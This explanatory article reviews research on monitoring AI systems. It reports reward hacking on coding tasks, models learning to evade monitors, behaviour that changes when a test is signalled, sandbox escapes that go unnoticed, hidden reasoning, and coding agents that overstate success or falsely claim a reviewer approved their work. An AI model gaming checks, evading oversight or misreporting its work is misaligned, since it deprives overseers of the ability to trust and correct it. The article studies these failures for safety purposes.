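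In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a small model programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on. With ordinary monitors, most training runs still ended in cheating, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, because the model can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern.

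In another case of correlated failure, a model that learned to get past one monitor also got better at getting past others. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other AI judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%.

Easier problems reduced cheating. Without any monitor, the AI cheated in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones. Hochberg's model predicts this, since honest work is more worthwhile when the AI can expect to succeed.

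Wong and colleagues then combined easier tasks, stronger AI judges and more sensitive thresholds in two other settings. When the model answered medical questions, this reduced how often it agreed with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing. When it wrote biographies, the improved judge eliminated the extra invented facts that training had encouraged, but an improved detector of the model's internal activity hardly helped. The study used one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

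Hochberg also reanalysed a public set of training runs in which coding models earned a reward for passing one visible test. The developers held back other tests and used deception detectors to set the penalties. A model that passes the visible test far more often than the full set has probably learned to pass that test instead of solving the problem.

| Strength of penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap of more than 30 points |
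|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

Models trained with stronger penalties behaved better, which is evidence for training against a monitor. But a low detector score was weak evidence that a particular model was honest. Of the 266 models trained with a penalty, 119 had low scores, and 75 of those still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg applied a second check, which 67 of the 119 passed, but 33 of those still had a gap that large.

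### Tasks with less monitoring

Misbehaviour can also survive on tasks that training doesn't cover. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Hochberg cites, studied models that had learned to cheat in the environments Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when they worked as agents.

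This resembles displacement, but nothing necessarily moved. An attacker with a fixed budget has more time for channel B when he leaves channel A, whereas a model has no fixed amount of misbehaviour to spread around. Training may simply have left the agents' behaviour as it was. The benefits of monitoring can spread too. When the same researchers penalised the original cheating during training, they prevented both the cheating and the broader misbehaviour that otherwise followed from it. (The cheating was blatant, so their monitor could catch it easily.)

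A model may also behave differently when it sees signs that someone is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when an added line said the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative, but if a similar effect occurs elsewhere, a model's behaviour under observation would be a poor guide to its behaviour in general. Monitoring that gives no sign of which tasks it covers would reduce the problem, much as hidden Lojack transmitters made every car a risk for thieves.

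### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that monitorability could decline, based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

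Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the study managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

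The institute also told models to try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

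These tests measure how well models can evade a monitor when asked to, not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Models can also become harder to monitor without being trained against monitors. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can also give them more control over what they write. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. An earlier, more reassuring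 OpenAI study found that models' control over what they write decreased with further training.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal enough to a monitor, even when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures in such cases, though it tested only harmless behaviour and fairly small models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning, but whether that improvement would survive further training is untested.

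### When agents check each other

AI systems can also fail to supervise one another when they have no incentive to hide anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, they had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

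Teams of agents chose cheaper and more dangerous software than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the software chosen by teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the software chosen by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

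The teams tested the finished sepsis software less often, found fewer problems, and were less likely to fix those they found. Each agent concentrated on its own part, and none checked the whole. In a statistical analysis, the differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the agents were Claude models with a shared goal, so the study doesn't test monitors that face an opponent. But it suggests that adding reviewers achieves little if each sees only part of the work. Hochberg makes the related point that many agents could carry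 out a harmful plan in steps that each look harmless.

### Lower risk or false confidence

The case for monitoring is that even a poor monitor stops much more harm than people can stop alone. If the monitor in the first example missed half of what it now catches, people would still stop about three harmful tasks a day, 35 times as many as with the random sample. Misbehaviour also occurs in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2% (the two groups may overlap). Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

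Models also still reveal a lot in their reasoning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records that investigators examined, but they wrote openly about doing so, and a monitor that read their reasoning could have raised an alarm.

On the other hand, a monitor can make a company feel safer than it is. Suppose the people in the example use their spare time to read 500 tasks a day, chosen at random from those the monitor has passed. If training taught the agents to do harm only in ways that the monitor misses, its correct flags would fall from seven a day to none, which would look like a success. The readers would need about 22 days on average to find the first harmful task, and by then the agents would have carried out about 220.

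A company that trusts its monitor may also take more risks. In the example, the monitor cuts the harmful tasks that get through from 9.91 a day to 3.7. If the company then gives its agents 2.7 times as much work, the harm returns to its old level. It could return sooner if the company also gives the agents access to more valuable systems. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote, according to The Stack, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. About a day later, OpenAI said it would release GPT-6 Astra within days, though AISI had found in a review that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

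The case for monitoring is stronger if the company would run the same agents without it. That is often a realistic assumption for work already under way. It is less realistic when the company is deciding whether to give agents new powers, because that decision may depend on the monitor's results. If it does, the company needs evidence from outside the monitor.

Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that the developer never uses to train or choose models. In the earlier example, the training monitor flags 6% of tasks. An independent monitor that caught 60% of concealed cheating would flag 18%, showing that the penalty had hidden some cheating. If both flagged 6%, either cheating would be rarer than it seemed or both monitors would be missing the same cases. The experiments by Wong and colleagues make the latter a serious possibility, so the second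 check should use different evidence, such as whether the finished work passes tests that the model has never seen.

Outside groups are starting to make such checks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models and monitoring systems. Their findings will be most informative if OpenAI doesn't then train its models to pass the same checks.
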